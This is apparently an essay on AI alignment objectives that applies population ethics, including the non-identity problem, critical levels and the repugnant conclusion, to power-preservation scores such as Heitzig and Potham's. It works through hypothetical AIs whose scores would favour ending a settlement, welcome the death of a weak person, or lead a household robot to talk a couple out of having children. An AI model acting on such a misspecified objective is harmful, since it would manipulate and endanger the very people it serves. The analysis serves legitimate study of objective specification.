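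With SPEND as the baseline and KEEP as the action, the four present people contribute one bit each. Each of the other eight people exists under only one of the two options, so the program is missing a value for each. If it skips them, the penalty is 4 bits, and the designer has adopted the narrow view, perhaps without noticing. If it fills the gaps with zeros, the penalty is 4 + 24 + 40 = 68 bits. The penalty for moving from KEEP to SPEND is then also 68 bits, so the AI would try to avoid changing who is born, whether the change left later people with more power or less.

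When the penalty covers gains, skipping the missing people has an odd effect of its own. With KEEP as the baseline, SPEND incurs a penalty of 4 bits, so the AI avoids it. The penalty arises only because SPEND would make the present people more powerful, not because of what happens to their successors.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation from the AI's own prospects to arbitrary scoring functions, which makes it easier to substitute a person's power. It also adjusts the penalty's weight during use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer would still have to decide what value to enter for someone who exists in only one of the outcomes being compared.

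### Formal definitions of harm

Other researchers start from the person and define what it is for an AI to harm them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build on the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compare the act with a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment:

harm = expected value of max(0, the person's utility under the default − their utility under the action), given what actually happened

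"Counterfactual Harm" opens with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive, so an AI that looks only at survival rates would rate the treatments equally. But half of the patients killed by the riskier treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the safer treatment's is 0. An AI can account for this by maximising utility minus some multiple of harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

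This definition concerns a single "user", and its main examples are patients and an investor, all of whom exist whatever the AI does. If we apply it to a later person under SPEND, with KEEP as the default, the formula has no default utility to use. If the program skips the comparison, the calculated harm is zero.

A designer might respond by dropping the comparison with what would have happened and scoring only what does happen. Richens and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on outcomes there is some change in the environment after which it favours needlessly harmful actions, even if the AI retrains. An objective that totals everyone's power is one of these. It can account for the people who exist under SPEND, but it cannot reliably avoid harming the people who would exist anyway.

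Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default level of utility. On their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than one that is better for the person.

The default depends on what people can reasonably expect. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. The second condition covers cases such as a disease with no permanent cure. Successful surgery brings the patient temporary relief but still leaves them below the default of good health. Calling the surgery harmful would be strange, because nothing better was possible.

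The later people under SPEND resemble this patient. Suppose the default is 8 bits and Ada, one of the later people, has 6. She falls below the default, but she does not exist under KEEP, so no alternative seems to give her a better outcome.

The definition could change this verdict because it lets us hold some facts fixed when we ask what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. The heart attack still caused his death. To get this result, Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. We could likewise hold fixed the fact that Ada exists and ask what would have happened under KEEP. She would have had 10 bits, so SPEND would count as harming her.

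This works only if the designer treats Ada's existence as a step between the policy and its outcome, because the definition does not allow holding part of the outcome fixed. Richens and colleagues have a similar method, which ignores an action's effects along chosen causal paths. If we ignore the path through Ada's existence, SPEND does her 4 bits of harm. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths gives the modeller a lot of freedom to tailor the result, but their own definition leaves some of the same freedom here.

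They do not discuss cases like Ada's. They cite work by Bontly and Gardner on the non-identity problem, and their definition is close to Bontly's, but their examples involve people such as drivers, patients and waiters. Holding existence fixed is a promising way to express a complaint on Ada's behalf, although it compares her life with one that the AI could have given her only by extraordinary luck. It also gives no objection to END, which leaves no later person whose existence we could hold fixed.

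### The case for the narrow view

The narrow view is more attractive than its verdict on SPEND suggests. The people who live under SPEND may wish they had more power, but they cannot say that KEEP would have given it to them. The people who would have lived under KEEP never exist, so they cannot complain either. According to what Parfit calls the *No Complainants Claim*, an act is wrong only if it wrongs some particular person, living now or later. This claim is less restrictive than the Narrow Deontic Principle, because we can wrong people without making them worse off.

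Parfit accepts that the claim has moral force. It fits the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that no one could reasonably reject. But Parfit thinks morality involves more than complaints. We can avoid giving anyone grounds for complaint by doing nothing, but people have reason to be grateful to us only if we do something good for them. This difference matters for an AI meant to increase human power as well as avoid reducing it.

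The narrow view also explains why we have no duty to create people. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should want people to be happy, but need not mind whether extra happy people come to exist. Similarly, a designer may want an AI to give people power without wanting it to create more people who have power. The narrow term is an advantage in an AI with influence over a whole society, because it gives the AI no reason to press anyone to have children, or to take power from existing people to support a larger population.

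But this neutrality also covers people who will have no power at all. Most people think it is wrong to create a child whose life will be miserable but permissible not to create a happy one, a pair of beliefs philosophers call *the asymmetry*. The narrow term supports only the second belief, because an AI could bring about a generation with zero bits of power each and the term would record no loss.

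### Boonin's defence and Parfit's reply

David Boonin defends the narrow view of wrongness in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014). He considers Wilma, who conceives a child with a disease or disability because she finds it inconvenient to take some pills first. If she had taken them, she would have had a different, healthy child. Boonin concludes that she does nothing wrong, though he admits that this seems implausible.

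Boonin argues that the conclusion is easier to accept than it looks. As Parfit reports the argument, most of us think that a rich person does nothing wrong by keeping a small sum of money that would have saved a distant child's life. Morality does not always require us to prevent things from going much worse, and Wilma's choice may be another example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Boonin's explanation for our contrary intuition. People who are badly off have usually been made worse off by something. We find it hard to remember that non-identity cases are different, so we see a wrong where there is none. The encyclopedia replies that philosophers have kept the difference clearly in mind since Parfit's work and still think that depletion is wrong.

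Boonin is more troubled by a case in which a wealthy society chooses a risky energy policy for a slightly higher standard of living, and five hundred years later toxic waste kills tens of thousands of people who would not have existed without that policy. He calls the claim that the society's choice is not wrong the "Even More Implausible Conclusion", but he accepts it because he thinks every other solution to the non-identity problem is less plausible.

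Parfit instead thinks we act wrongly if we make things go much worse when we had another option that was worse for nobody, violated no rights and was not objectionable in some other way. On this view, Wilma acts wrongly if she doesn't take the pills when she could do so with no real sacrifice. Boonin could answer that avoiding the worse outcome usually does require sacrifice. Parfit replies that how much people must sacrifice is a separate question from whether an act can be wrong when it is worse for no one. Cases that require no sacrifice are enough to answer the second question, and Parfit seems right that such an act can be wrong.

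Boonin's defence is about which acts are wrong, not which outcomes are worse. So even if it succeeded, it would not justify a narrow AI objective. It gives no reason to build an AI that ranks SPEND as equal to KEEP, let alone above it.

Parfit's principle does not directly condemn SPEND either, because each present person has one bit less under KEEP. But suppose the AI finds a way to follow KEEP that leaves each present person with 12 bits under both policies. KEEP is then worse for nobody and gives each later person 1,024 assured goals instead of 64. The narrow term nevertheless scores the two policies equally, so an AI with no other objective would have no reason to prefer KEEP.

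## Counting power regardless of whose it is

For an AI to favour the costless version of KEEP, its score must give weight to people who would not exist under SPEND. An impersonal score does this by ignoring who has the power. Formally, it satisfies *anonymity*, which means that the score of an outcome depends only on how many people have each level of power. SPEND is therefore scored only as four people with 12 bits and four with 6, and KEEP as four with 11 and four with 10.

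Heitzig and Potham adopt anonymity as an axiom for their score of everyone's power at a given moment. Another axiom, individualism, requires the score to depend only on individual power levels.

Anonymity also has a weaker form, which requires only that an outcome stay equally good if the people in it trade places. If Ada has 6 bits and Ben has 10, swapping their amounts makes the outcome neither better nor worse. This does not cover replacing Ada with someone who exists only in the other outcome, so an intergenerational term needs the stronger form. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) in effect builds in the stronger form by numbering the members of every population of n people from 1 to n, which leaves no way to record that two populations of the same size contain different people. The same numbering led to a false loss of 4 bits per person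 in a narrow score, but it does no harm in an anonymous score.

A score computed from the state of the world is impersonal unless a programmer adds identities. Heitzig and Potham's AI scores each state it might bring about and leans towards actions that lead to higher scores. It doesn't check whether a person with 6 bits of power in one state is the same person as someone with 10 bits in another. A narrow score needs an extra step that matches people across outcomes, so a designer who has never heard of the non-identity problem has probably built an impersonal objective.

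Heitzig and Potham's anonymity applies only among people in the same moment. When they combine moments, they add an axiom of impatience, under which moving power to an earlier time raises the score. Parfit thinks that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. He points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths 500 years from now. Moving from SPEND to KEEP takes a total of 4 bits from the present people and gives later people 16. An AI that added bits and discounted them at 5% a year would prefer SPEND if the gain came at least 29 years after the loss. The scores below use no discount.

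### Populations of the same size

Parfit's *Same Number Quality Claim*, or *Q*, applies when the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes. Under *Q*, one outcome is worse if the people who live in it are worse off than the people who would have lived in the other.

Anonymity leads to Q in two steps. Suppose KEEP leaves each present person with 12 bits, and compare it with an imagined outcome in which the later people who exist under SPEND have 10 bits each. This outcome is better than SPEND, because four people gain and nobody loses. It has the same number of people at each level as KEEP, so by anonymity the two are equally good. KEEP is therefore better than SPEND. The argument holds even though no policy could produce the imagined outcome.

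In the original example, KEEP leaves each present person with one bit less than SPEND does, so the argument must also assume that an outcome gets no worse if some bits pass from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. If each present person in SPEND gives one bit to a later person, four people have 11 bits and four have 7. Raising the four with 7 to 10 gives the same distribution as KEEP, so KEEP is again better. This assumption is less mild than it sounds, because passing on one bit here takes 2,048 assured goals from one person and gives 64 to another.

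Q does not settle how strong the objection to SPEND is. We might think SPEND would be worse still if the same later people could have had more power. Parfit denies this with a medical example. A health service can afford only one of two programmes:

- Doctors test women during pregnancy and treat a condition that would otherwise disable the child.
- Doctors test women before conception and advise those with a temporary, untreatable condition to wait two months, because conceiving sooner would lead to a child with the same disability.

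With either programme, 1,000 more children a year are born without the disability. If the service cancels the pregnancy tests, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that doctors could have cured. The same number will have the disability if it cancels the other programme, but those children would not have existed if the programme had continued.

Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, a position he calls the *No-Difference View*, and reports that more people agree with him than disagree. Equally many people have the disability either way, and those whom doctors could have cured are no worse off than the others. In his example, none of the children has been conceived yet. An anonymous score goes further and treats taking 4 bits of lifetime power from someone already alive as no worse than creating a person with 4 bits fewer than another person would have had.

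Q has an uncomfortable consequence for the people who do come to exist. When a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man whose mother had been 14 when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times* to ask whether the politician's view implied that the world would be better without him. Parfit thinks it did imply something close to this, and that the view is right, because a child born later would probably have had a better life. He adds that this does not make the man's existence bad, or mean that the man or his mother ought to regret it. The same can be said about the later people under SPEND.

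### Populations of different sizes

Several principles imply Q and then disagree when the numbers differ. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, surveys the main ones for welfare. In terms of power, three of them are:

- total score = sum of I(h) over every person h
- average score = total score ÷ number of people
- critical-level score = sum of (I(h) − c) over every person h

Here c is the *critical level*, the level of power at which adding one more person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The total score is the special case where c is 0. If c is 8 bits, the settlement's four options score as follows.

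| Option | People | Total | Average | Critical level of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEND | 8 | 72 | 9 | 8 |
| KEEP | 8 | 84 | 10.5 | 20 |
| GROW | 20 | 140 | 7 | −20 |
| END | 4 | 48 | 12 | 16 |

The only ranking that all the scores share is KEEP above SPEND. The total ranks GROW first and END last, while the average ranks END first and GROW last. The critical-level score ranks GROW first if c is below about 4.7 bits, KEEP first if c is between 4.7 and 9, and END first if c is higher. Even if KEEP looks sensible, a designer would need some independent reason for choosing a value of c that ranks it first.

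As Greaves notes, a total score requires a meaningful zero, and for welfare this is usually the level at which a life becomes worth living. Zero bits marks no such threshold. The total also depends on how finely the AI's model divides goals. Suppose a coarser model treats every 32 similar goals as one, which gives everyone in the settlement 5 fewer bits. The totals become 32 for SPEND, 44 for KEEP, 40 for GROW and 28 for END, so KEEP overtakes GROW although nothing in anyone's life has changed. Each average falls by 5 bits, so their order stays the same.

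The average has a different weakness. It should presumably include everyone who ever lives, so the dead affect whether new people improve the world. *In Defense of Repugnance* gives the example of the ancient Egyptians: if they were very numerous and very happy, having a child now is more likely to make the world worse. Suppose 20 earlier settlers had 2 bits each. The averages are then 4.5 for GROW, 4.4 for KEEP, 4 for SPEND and 3.7 for END, so the first and last options swap places. An AI would have to study the settlement's history to decide whether it should continue. Averaging only over people alive at the time would avoid this, but then the death of anyone with below-average power would raise the score.

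### Many people with one bit each

Parfit's *repugnant conclusion* is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Total scores have the same implication for power. Ten billion people with 12 bits each have 120 billion bits in total, so 121 billion people with one bit each would score higher. In the settlement, 85 people who can each choose between two assured outcomes would outrank the eight people under KEEP.

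I think the power version is more troubling than the welfare version. A person with one bit, meaning two assured goals, could be healthy, loved and content, and a world full of such people might be a good one. But the power score doesn't depend on whether their lives are good. In the welfare version everyone in the larger population at least has a life worth living, whereas 85 people in constant pain would outrank KEEP on power as long as each had one choice. The conclusion also defeats the purpose of the objective. Designers protect power because they fear that people will lose control over their lives, and here nobody in the higher-scoring world controls much.

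One argument for the conclusion does not begin with a total score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* presents it as a series of steps, and the settlement can illustrate the first few. SPEND is the same as END except for four extra people. If adding people with worthwhile lives cannot make an outcome worse, SPEND is not worse than END. KEEP is better than SPEND because it has a higher average and spreads power more equally. KEEP is therefore better than END.

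Many people will welcome that result, but we can repeat the steps. We could add eight people with 2 bits each to KEEP and then give everyone 6.5 bits, slightly above the new average. If we continue, we end up with a vast population in which each person has hardly any power. Average and critical-level scores can block the argument at the first step, where people are added, and in the table both rank SPEND below END. Adding people is also less convincing for power than for welfare. Extra people with worthwhile lives may be glad to be alive, but because of their welfare rather than their 6 bits of power.

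In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers and economists, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that its other properties may be decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion or any particular theory, and their reasons differ. Some think our intuitions are unreliable because we cannot grasp very large numbers, or because we wrongly picture lives barely worth living as bad. They also note that Parfit later called his own reasoning a mistake, because we cannot reject strong arguments merely by finding their conclusions implausible. Even so, his original verdict is still the dominant one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

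They also suggest that the conclusion may never affect a real decision, because the enormous population may not be possible. This is less reassuring for an AI that adds up bits. Suppose a settlement's resources can secure 4,096 goals in all, and the AI divides them equally among however many people there are.

| People | Assured goals each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 12 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 40 |
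| 1,024 | 4 | 2,048 |
| 1,365 | 3 | 2,163 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0 |

The total is highest when each person has about three assured goals. People need some food and shelter before they can pursue any goal, so a real optimum would probably have fewer people with more each. But the pressure towards a large population with little power exists even if the population can't grow without limit.

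Averaging avoids the original conclusion, but Zuber and colleagues observe that similar ones appear when we add people to an unchanged population. If 1,000 people have zero bits each, averaging favors adding 200 people with one bit each over adding ten people with 12 bits each, because the first raises the average to 0.17 and the second to 0.12.

### Adding bits or adding goals

A designer could also add up the number of goals that people can secure. Because bits are logarithmic, this produces a very different ranking.

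| Option | Total bits | Total assured goals |
|---|---|---|
| SPEND | 72 | 16,640 |
| KEEP | 84 | 12,288 |
| GROW | 140 | 9,216 |
| END | 48 | 16,384 |

SPEND now ranks first, and even END ranks above KEEP. Both totals are anonymous, so anonymity alone does not show that KEEP is better than SPEND when the present people have to give something up. The earlier argument assumed that passing a bit from a more powerful person to a less powerful one does no harm, and a total of goals violates that assumption.

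Heitzig and Potham's reason for using a logarithm concerns separate areas of one person's life, so it does not settle which total is right for separate people. The reasoning extends to groups in one way. If two people have 64 assured goals each and their choices do not interfere, together they can bring about 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations, which is 12 bits. The total in bits therefore measures how many combinations a whole population could bring about. This meaning is clear, but it treats the population as a single agent, and nobody in it has the power to choose a combination.

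Adding up people's goals seems worse for an objective meant to prevent disempowerment. Raising one person from 12 to 13 bits adds 4,096 goals, which outweighs the 4,095 lost when 65 other people are reduced from 64 goals each to one. It also doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion, since 6,145 people with two goals each would still outrank KEEP.

### The cost of a critical level

A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion. If c is 8, each person with one bit lowers the score by 7, so adding more of them never raises it. A large enough population with just over 8 bits each still outranks any other population, but 8 bits is 256 assured goals, so this result is easier to accept.

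The drawback is the *sadistic conclusion*, that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare. Average scores also imply it. *In Defense of Repugnance* gives the example of a million people at a welfare level of 100. Adding a million miserable people at −10 lowers the average to 45, but adding two million people at +10, who are all glad to be alive, lowers it to 40.

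Individual power never falls below zero, so the power version compares people who have no choice with people who have some. With c at 8, adding one person with zero bits changes the score by −8, and adding five people with 6 bits each changes it by −10. An AI choosing between the two would create the one person with no control over anything rather than the five people with 64 assured goals each. The score is the same whether that one person is a contented patient under sedation, which makes the choice odd but not sadistic, or a prisoner in constant pain, in which case the name "sadistic" fits.

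Lowering c makes this problem milder but brings back something closer to the repugnant conclusion, which Greaves describes as a dilemma for critical-level theories. *Variable value* scores, which compromise between the total and the average, do not escape it. They multiply the average by a number that grows with the population but levels off. If that number is n ÷ (n + 4) for n people, KEEP scores 7, SPEND and END 6 each, and GROW about 5.8. This ranking is attractive, but Bossert and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, scores in a wide class that includes these must imply the sadistic conclusion if they avoid the repugnant one. Their result, one of several impossibility theorems in the field, still holds under any continuous, increasing rescaling that keeps zero in place, so counting each person's goals beyond the first instead of bits would not help. Heitzig and Potham's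 own score gives extra weight to the least powerful, which changes how births affect it.

### Whether people become containers

Many people object that impersonal theories seem to value individuals only as containers for something else. Wilson (2006), in *Respect of Utilitarianism*, discusses the philosopher Tom Regan's version of this objection, that classical utilitarians value people merely as receptacles for pleasure. Wilson replies that pleasures are states of individuals, so anyone who values a pleasure also values the individual who has it. The same is true of power, since an ability to attain goals has to be somebody's.

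That does not answer the worry that people become interchangeable. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell considers the charge that utilitarians treat individuals' interests as replaceable means to the total good. Chappell's *Separate people have independent value* compares this attitude to that of someone who wants to be rich, who values each dollar bill only as part of the total and does not mind exchanging one for another.

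Chappell replies that an impersonal theory does not require this attitude. Your happiness and mine can be distinct goods that matter equally, and a good person would have a separate desire for each. Such a person could accept a loss to you for a larger gain to me and still regret your loss. The philosopher Seth Lazar doubts that the two attitudes really differ. Chappell (2018) quotes him in *Constitutive Instrumentality* as saying that total well-being just is everyone's well-being taken together, so nobody could value the total for its own sake without also valuing the parts. The comparison with money suggests that someone could, since a fortune is also nothing more than its dollars.

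Chappell's reply works better for people than for an AI's objective. An AI with a single term for total power would rank every outcome the same way as an AI with a separate, equally weighted term for each person. Suppose both AIs score one moment at a time, and the set of people they count can change. If Rosa dies and a newcomer with the same power replaces her, neither AI records a loss. A designer who wants the AI to protect Rosa herself has to add something that refers to her, such as a rule against killing or a term for what each existing person could lose.

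## How births and extinction change a fair power score

A score that adds up bits or goals lets gains for powerful people outweigh losses to powerless ones. Heitzig and Potham limit this with a population score that gives the most weight to the people with the least power:

P = −log₂ of the sum, over every person h, of 2^(−ξ × I(h))

Here ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the score favours the weakest. When ξ is 1, each person adds one divided by their number of assured goals. Someone with 4,096 assured goals adds 1/4,096 to the sum, and someone with 64 adds 1/64. A larger sum means a lower score.

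If those two people are the whole population, P is 5.98. Giving the more powerful one one more bit raises P by about 0.01, while giving it to the other raises P by 0.98.

### The axioms behind the formula

The formula follows from nine axioms. Besides individualism and anonymity, four of them matter for births:

- P rises if one person gains power and everyone else's power stays the same.
- *Disempowerment focus*: adding an "all powerful" person, whose power grows without limit, does not change P.
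- *Delay invariance*: if a delay reduces everyone's ability to attain every goal by the same factor, the ranking of outcomes does not change.
- *Inequality aversion*: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, provided the first still has at least as much as the second.

The proof first shows that P must depend on a sum with one term per person, and that each term approaches zero as that person's power grows. A delay that affects everyone equally takes the same number of bits from each person. Only three shapes of term keep the ranking unchanged after such a loss: a straight line, an exponential that rises faster and faster, and an exponential that levels off. Inequality aversion rules out the first two, leaving −2^(−ξI) plus a constant. Disempowerment focus sets the constant to zero. A further axiom, about a single person whose life divides into independent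 areas, gives the logarithm.

Heitzig and Potham adopt disempowerment focus because they mainly worry that people will lose power, so they want the most powerful to carry little weight. This is sensible in a fixed population. When someone very powerful moves into a town, its powerless residents are no better off, and the town's score should not improve as if they were.

### Why every birth lowers the score

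When the population can change, the same axiom has the less welcome result that adding a powerful person can lower P. Suppose an all-powerful newcomer joins the town and P stays the same. If the newcomer's power then drops to 20 bits, which is still more than a million assured goals, P must fall, because one person has lost power and nobody else's has changed. The town therefore scores lower with the newcomer than without. The same reasoning works for any finite level of power and any value of ξ.

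For n people with I bits each, and ξ = 1, the formula becomes

P = I − log₂ n

Doubling the population lowers the score by one bit, so everyone would need twice as many assured goals to keep the score the same. If nobody is left, the sum is zero and P is infinite. An empty world therefore scores higher than any world with people in it, as it does on the view that only suffering matters.

This follows from the formula, but Heitzig and Potham do not claim it. In their examples, nobody enters or leaves the set of humans. They mention population ethics only when discussing very large contexts, and in the 2025 version they wrote that any other approach to alignment might face the same issues.

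But the problem can appear in a single household. Suppose a robot serves a couple with 12 bits of power each, so P is 11. They have a baby who can secure any one of four goals, which is 2 bits, and P falls to about 2. Even if the child grows up to have 12 bits, P recovers only to 10.42. A robot that counts whoever is alive would have a reason to talk the couple out of having children.

To rank the settlement's four options, an AI also has to combine the two generations. The published formula does this in much the same way as it combines people:

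long-run score = −log₂ of the sum, over every period, of 2^(−η × P)

The number η (eta) sets how much inequality between periods lowers the score. The full formula also discounts later periods, but the table leaves this out. The table treats each generation as one period and sets ξ and η to 1.

| Option | P of present people | P of later people | Long-run score |
|---|---|---|---|
| END | 10 | infinite (nobody) | 10 |
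| KEEP | 9 | 8 | 7.42 |
| SPEND | 10 | 4 | 3.98 |
| GROW | 9 | 2 | 1.99 |

Under KEEP, the present people add 4/2,048 to the sum and the later people add 4/1,024. The total of 6/1,024 gives a score of 7.42. KEEP beats SPEND, as it should on an impersonal view, but END beats both because its second period adds nothing to the sum.

A separate axiom gives the same result for time. It requires that adding a final moment in which everyone is all-powerful leaves the long-run score unchanged, so adding one in which people have finite power lowers it. Without discounting, a history that lasts twice as long at the same P scores one bit lower. Discounting shrinks the penalty for each later period but does not remove it.

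Because the score may miss something important, Heitzig and Potham have their AI choose an action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × score) instead of always maximising the score. A lower β allows more variety. This randomness offers little protection here, because with β = 5, the value in their 2025 experiment, the AI would be 7,776 times as likely to choose END as KEEP.

The 2025 version scores each moment as −(sum)^η, using the same sum over people. An empty world scores zero, and every other world scores below zero. With η = 1.1, the value used in the experiment, the four options rank in the same order.

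The same problem arises if the score is used only as a limit on an AI that otherwise follows instructions. One limit Heitzig and Potham suggest rules out actions expected to leave the long-run score below what it would be if P stayed at its present level. If the population doubled and each person's power stayed the same, P would be one bit lower and the AI would break the rule. If the population halved, everyone could lose half their assured goals without the AI breaking it.

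### Counting everyone who might exist

A programmer could keep the set of humans fixed by including everyone who might ever be born. In the settlement, that set has 28 people: the four present people, four possible successors under SPEND, another four under KEEP and sixteen under GROW. The programmer must then assign a level of power to those who never exist, and zero bits is the obvious choice. Each person who never exists therefore adds 1 to the sum.

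| Option | Added by people who exist | Added by people who never exist | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | 0.252 | 8 | −3.04 |
| KEEP | 0.006 | 20 | −4.32 |
| SPEND | 0.063 | 20 | −4.33 |
| END | 0.001 | 24 | −4.59 |

GROW is now best and END is worst. The difference between KEEP and SPEND almost disappears, even though KEEP gives each later person sixteen times as many assured goals. A realistic list of possible people would include one for each pair of egg and sperm that might meet, which would make the difference even smaller.

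The score now favours a birth even if it takes away almost all of a present person's power. Creating someone with one bit lowers the sum by 0.5, while reducing a present person from 12 bits to one raises it by slightly less than 0.5. The AI would therefore take a present person from 4,096 assured goals down to two in order to create one more person who also has two. This happens because the formula heavily penalises the loss of a person's last choice, and the program counts everyone who never exists as having lost theirs.

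Leaving someone out of the sum has the same effect as including them with infinite power. So the two versions differ only in the number they assign to people who have no level of power.

### When a death improves the score

Economists have found a similar flaw in measures of poverty. *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2007) points out that when poverty kills a poor person, poverty falls according to all commonly used measures. *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2012) calls this the *mortality paradox*, because measured poverty falls as the poor's chances of survival get worse. Suppose 20 of 100 young people are poor and nobody's income ever changes. If everyone reaches old age, 20% of the old are poor. If half of the poor die before then, the rate is 11%, and if all of them do, it is zero.

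A power score that counts only the living has the same flaw. Suppose three people have 12 bits each and a fourth has 6, so P is 5.93. If an AI raises the fourth person to 12 bits, P becomes 10. If the fourth person dies instead, P becomes 10.42, so the death improves the score more than helping that person does. The poverty rate at least gets worse when a rich person dies, but P improves no matter who dies.

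The economists' remedy is to keep counting people who have died. In a 2003 version of their paper, Kanbur and Mukherjee ask whether deaths from poverty in the Middle Ages should add to poverty today. They propose counting a *relevant set*, which is everyone who would be alive now if they had lived to a standard age, such as 80.

The method also requires assigning an income to the dead, and the choice makes a large difference. In Belgian data, Lefebvre and colleagues found that poverty rates rose by about one percentage point when they assigned people who had died early the incomes they had when alive. The rates rose by 6 to 7 points when they instead used the income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. This second adjustment treats an early death as a form of poverty in itself.

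Power has no equivalent of that income, because a person's power does not determine whether their life is worth continuing. A designer could count each dead person as having zero bits of power until the date they would have turned 80. In the group of four, the death of the least powerful person would then lower P from 5.93 to about zero, so the AI would have a strong reason to prevent it. Heitzig and Potham's fixed set also keeps counting people after they die, but without a cut-off age it would count them forever.

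The remedy works for people who have died but not for people who are never conceived, because the program needs a date of birth to work out how long to keep counting someone. If the present people under END all live to 80, nobody is missing from the relevant set and END still ranks first.

Scoring whole lives does not solve the problem by itself. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's power over time before combining people, but each birth still adds a term to the sum and lowers the score. If the program stops counting a person at death, a shorter life scores better than a longer one. Eighty years at 12 bits give a lifetime score of 5.68, while forty years give 6.68. Counting the missing forty years as zero bits each lowers the second figure to −5.32, which corrects the error about early death, but births still lower the score.

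### Dividing by the number of people

An averaged score divides the sum by the number of people before taking the logarithm, so a group in which everyone has I bits scores I, whatever its size. Averaging over everyone who ever lives in the settlement gives 12 for END, 10.42 for KEEP, 6.98 for SPEND and 6.31 for GROW. END still scores highest because in every other option later people have less power than present people, which lowers the average.

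Averaging each generation separately raises a different problem, since END has no later generation to average. If the program skips the empty period, END scores 12 and ranks first. If it enters zero bits instead, END scores about zero and ranks last. How a programmer handles this seemingly routine missing value could therefore determine whether the AI favours extinction.

The mortality paradox also remains if the average covers only the living. In the group of four, the averaged score rises from 7.93 to 12 if the weakest person dies, just as it does if the AI gives that person 12 bits.

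Averaging is also incompatible with disempowerment focus. *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality* (Subramanian, 2012) discusses two similar axioms for poverty. *Population focus* requires that measured poverty stay unchanged when someone who is not poor is added. *Replication invariance* requires that it stay unchanged when everyone in the population is duplicated the same number of times.

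A small example shows why the power versions conflict. Start with one person who has 6 bits of power. Replication invariance implies that adding a second person with 6 bits does not change the score. Disempowerment focus implies that adding an all-powerful person does not change it either. The score is therefore the same whether the second person has 6 bits or is all-powerful, although it is supposed to rise with a person's power. *An aspect of variable population poverty comparisons* (Hassoun and Subramanian, 2012) proves that replication invariance, which economists generally consider innocuous, conflicts with other plausible axioms for measuring poverty.

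Which axiom to give up depends on the purpose of the score. Chakravarty, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2002), in *Population Growth and Poverty Measurement*, ask whether poverty has risen when the number of poor people grows but their share of the population falls. Economists tend to say it has fallen. People who work with the poor tend to disagree, because they see more people in soup kitchens.

An AI that helps people with little power is like the soup kitchen, and P reasonably measures how much work it has left. The problem is making P the AI's goal. A soup kitchen can sensibly count the people who still need a meal, but nobody would want it to lower that count by any means available.

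### Setting a finite critical level

A designer could also give absent people some finite level of power, c, between zero and infinity. This c is a critical level, and with ξ = 1 each person who exists contributes

2^(−c) − 2^(−I)

A person's contribution is positive if they have more than c bits. With c at 8, KEEP now ranks first. The sums for the settlement, multiplied by 1,024 for readability, are 26 for KEEP, 15 for END, −33 for SPEND and −178 for GROW.

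Once the score includes c, it is no longer delay-invariant. Suppose delays halve everyone's ability to attain every goal. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred setting for individual power, ζ = 2, everyone loses two bits. The sum for KEEP falls to 8 and the sum for END only to 12, so END now ranks first. Delays can cause such a reversal only between populations of different sizes. When the sizes are equal, the terms containing c cancel out, so KEEP stays ahead of SPEND whatever the delay.

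The reversal is partly reasonable. After the delay, the later people under KEEP have 8 bits each, exactly the critical level, so their existence no longer improves the outcome, and KEEP is still worse than END for the present people. The greater worry is that this ranking, like the total score's, depends on how finely the AI's model divides goals. Treating every four similar goals as one would also leave everyone with two fewer bits, and the AI would switch from continuing the settlement to ending it.

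No other critical level avoids this. If delay invariance has to hold between populations of different sizes, the constant in each person's term must be zero, and the straight-line term fails too. That leaves two exponentials. Every birth is bad under the one that levels off. Every birth is good under the one that rises ever faster, including the birth of someone with zero bits, but inequality aversion rules that one out.

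Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson found a similar dilemma for welfare in *Price-independent welfare prescriptions and population size* (1999). They extended the economist Kevin Roberts's requirement that judgements about welfare not depend on prices, so that it also covered populations that can change in size. They showed that, under the extended requirement, either every additional person makes things worse or adding some people whose lives are not worth living makes things better.

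*Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (1999) examines the problem more generally. To avoid impossibility results, a ranking of populations of different sizes needs more information about people's welfare than a ranking of populations of the same size. For power, that would mean tying the critical level to something outside the AI's list of goals, so that the level keeps its meaning when the list changes.

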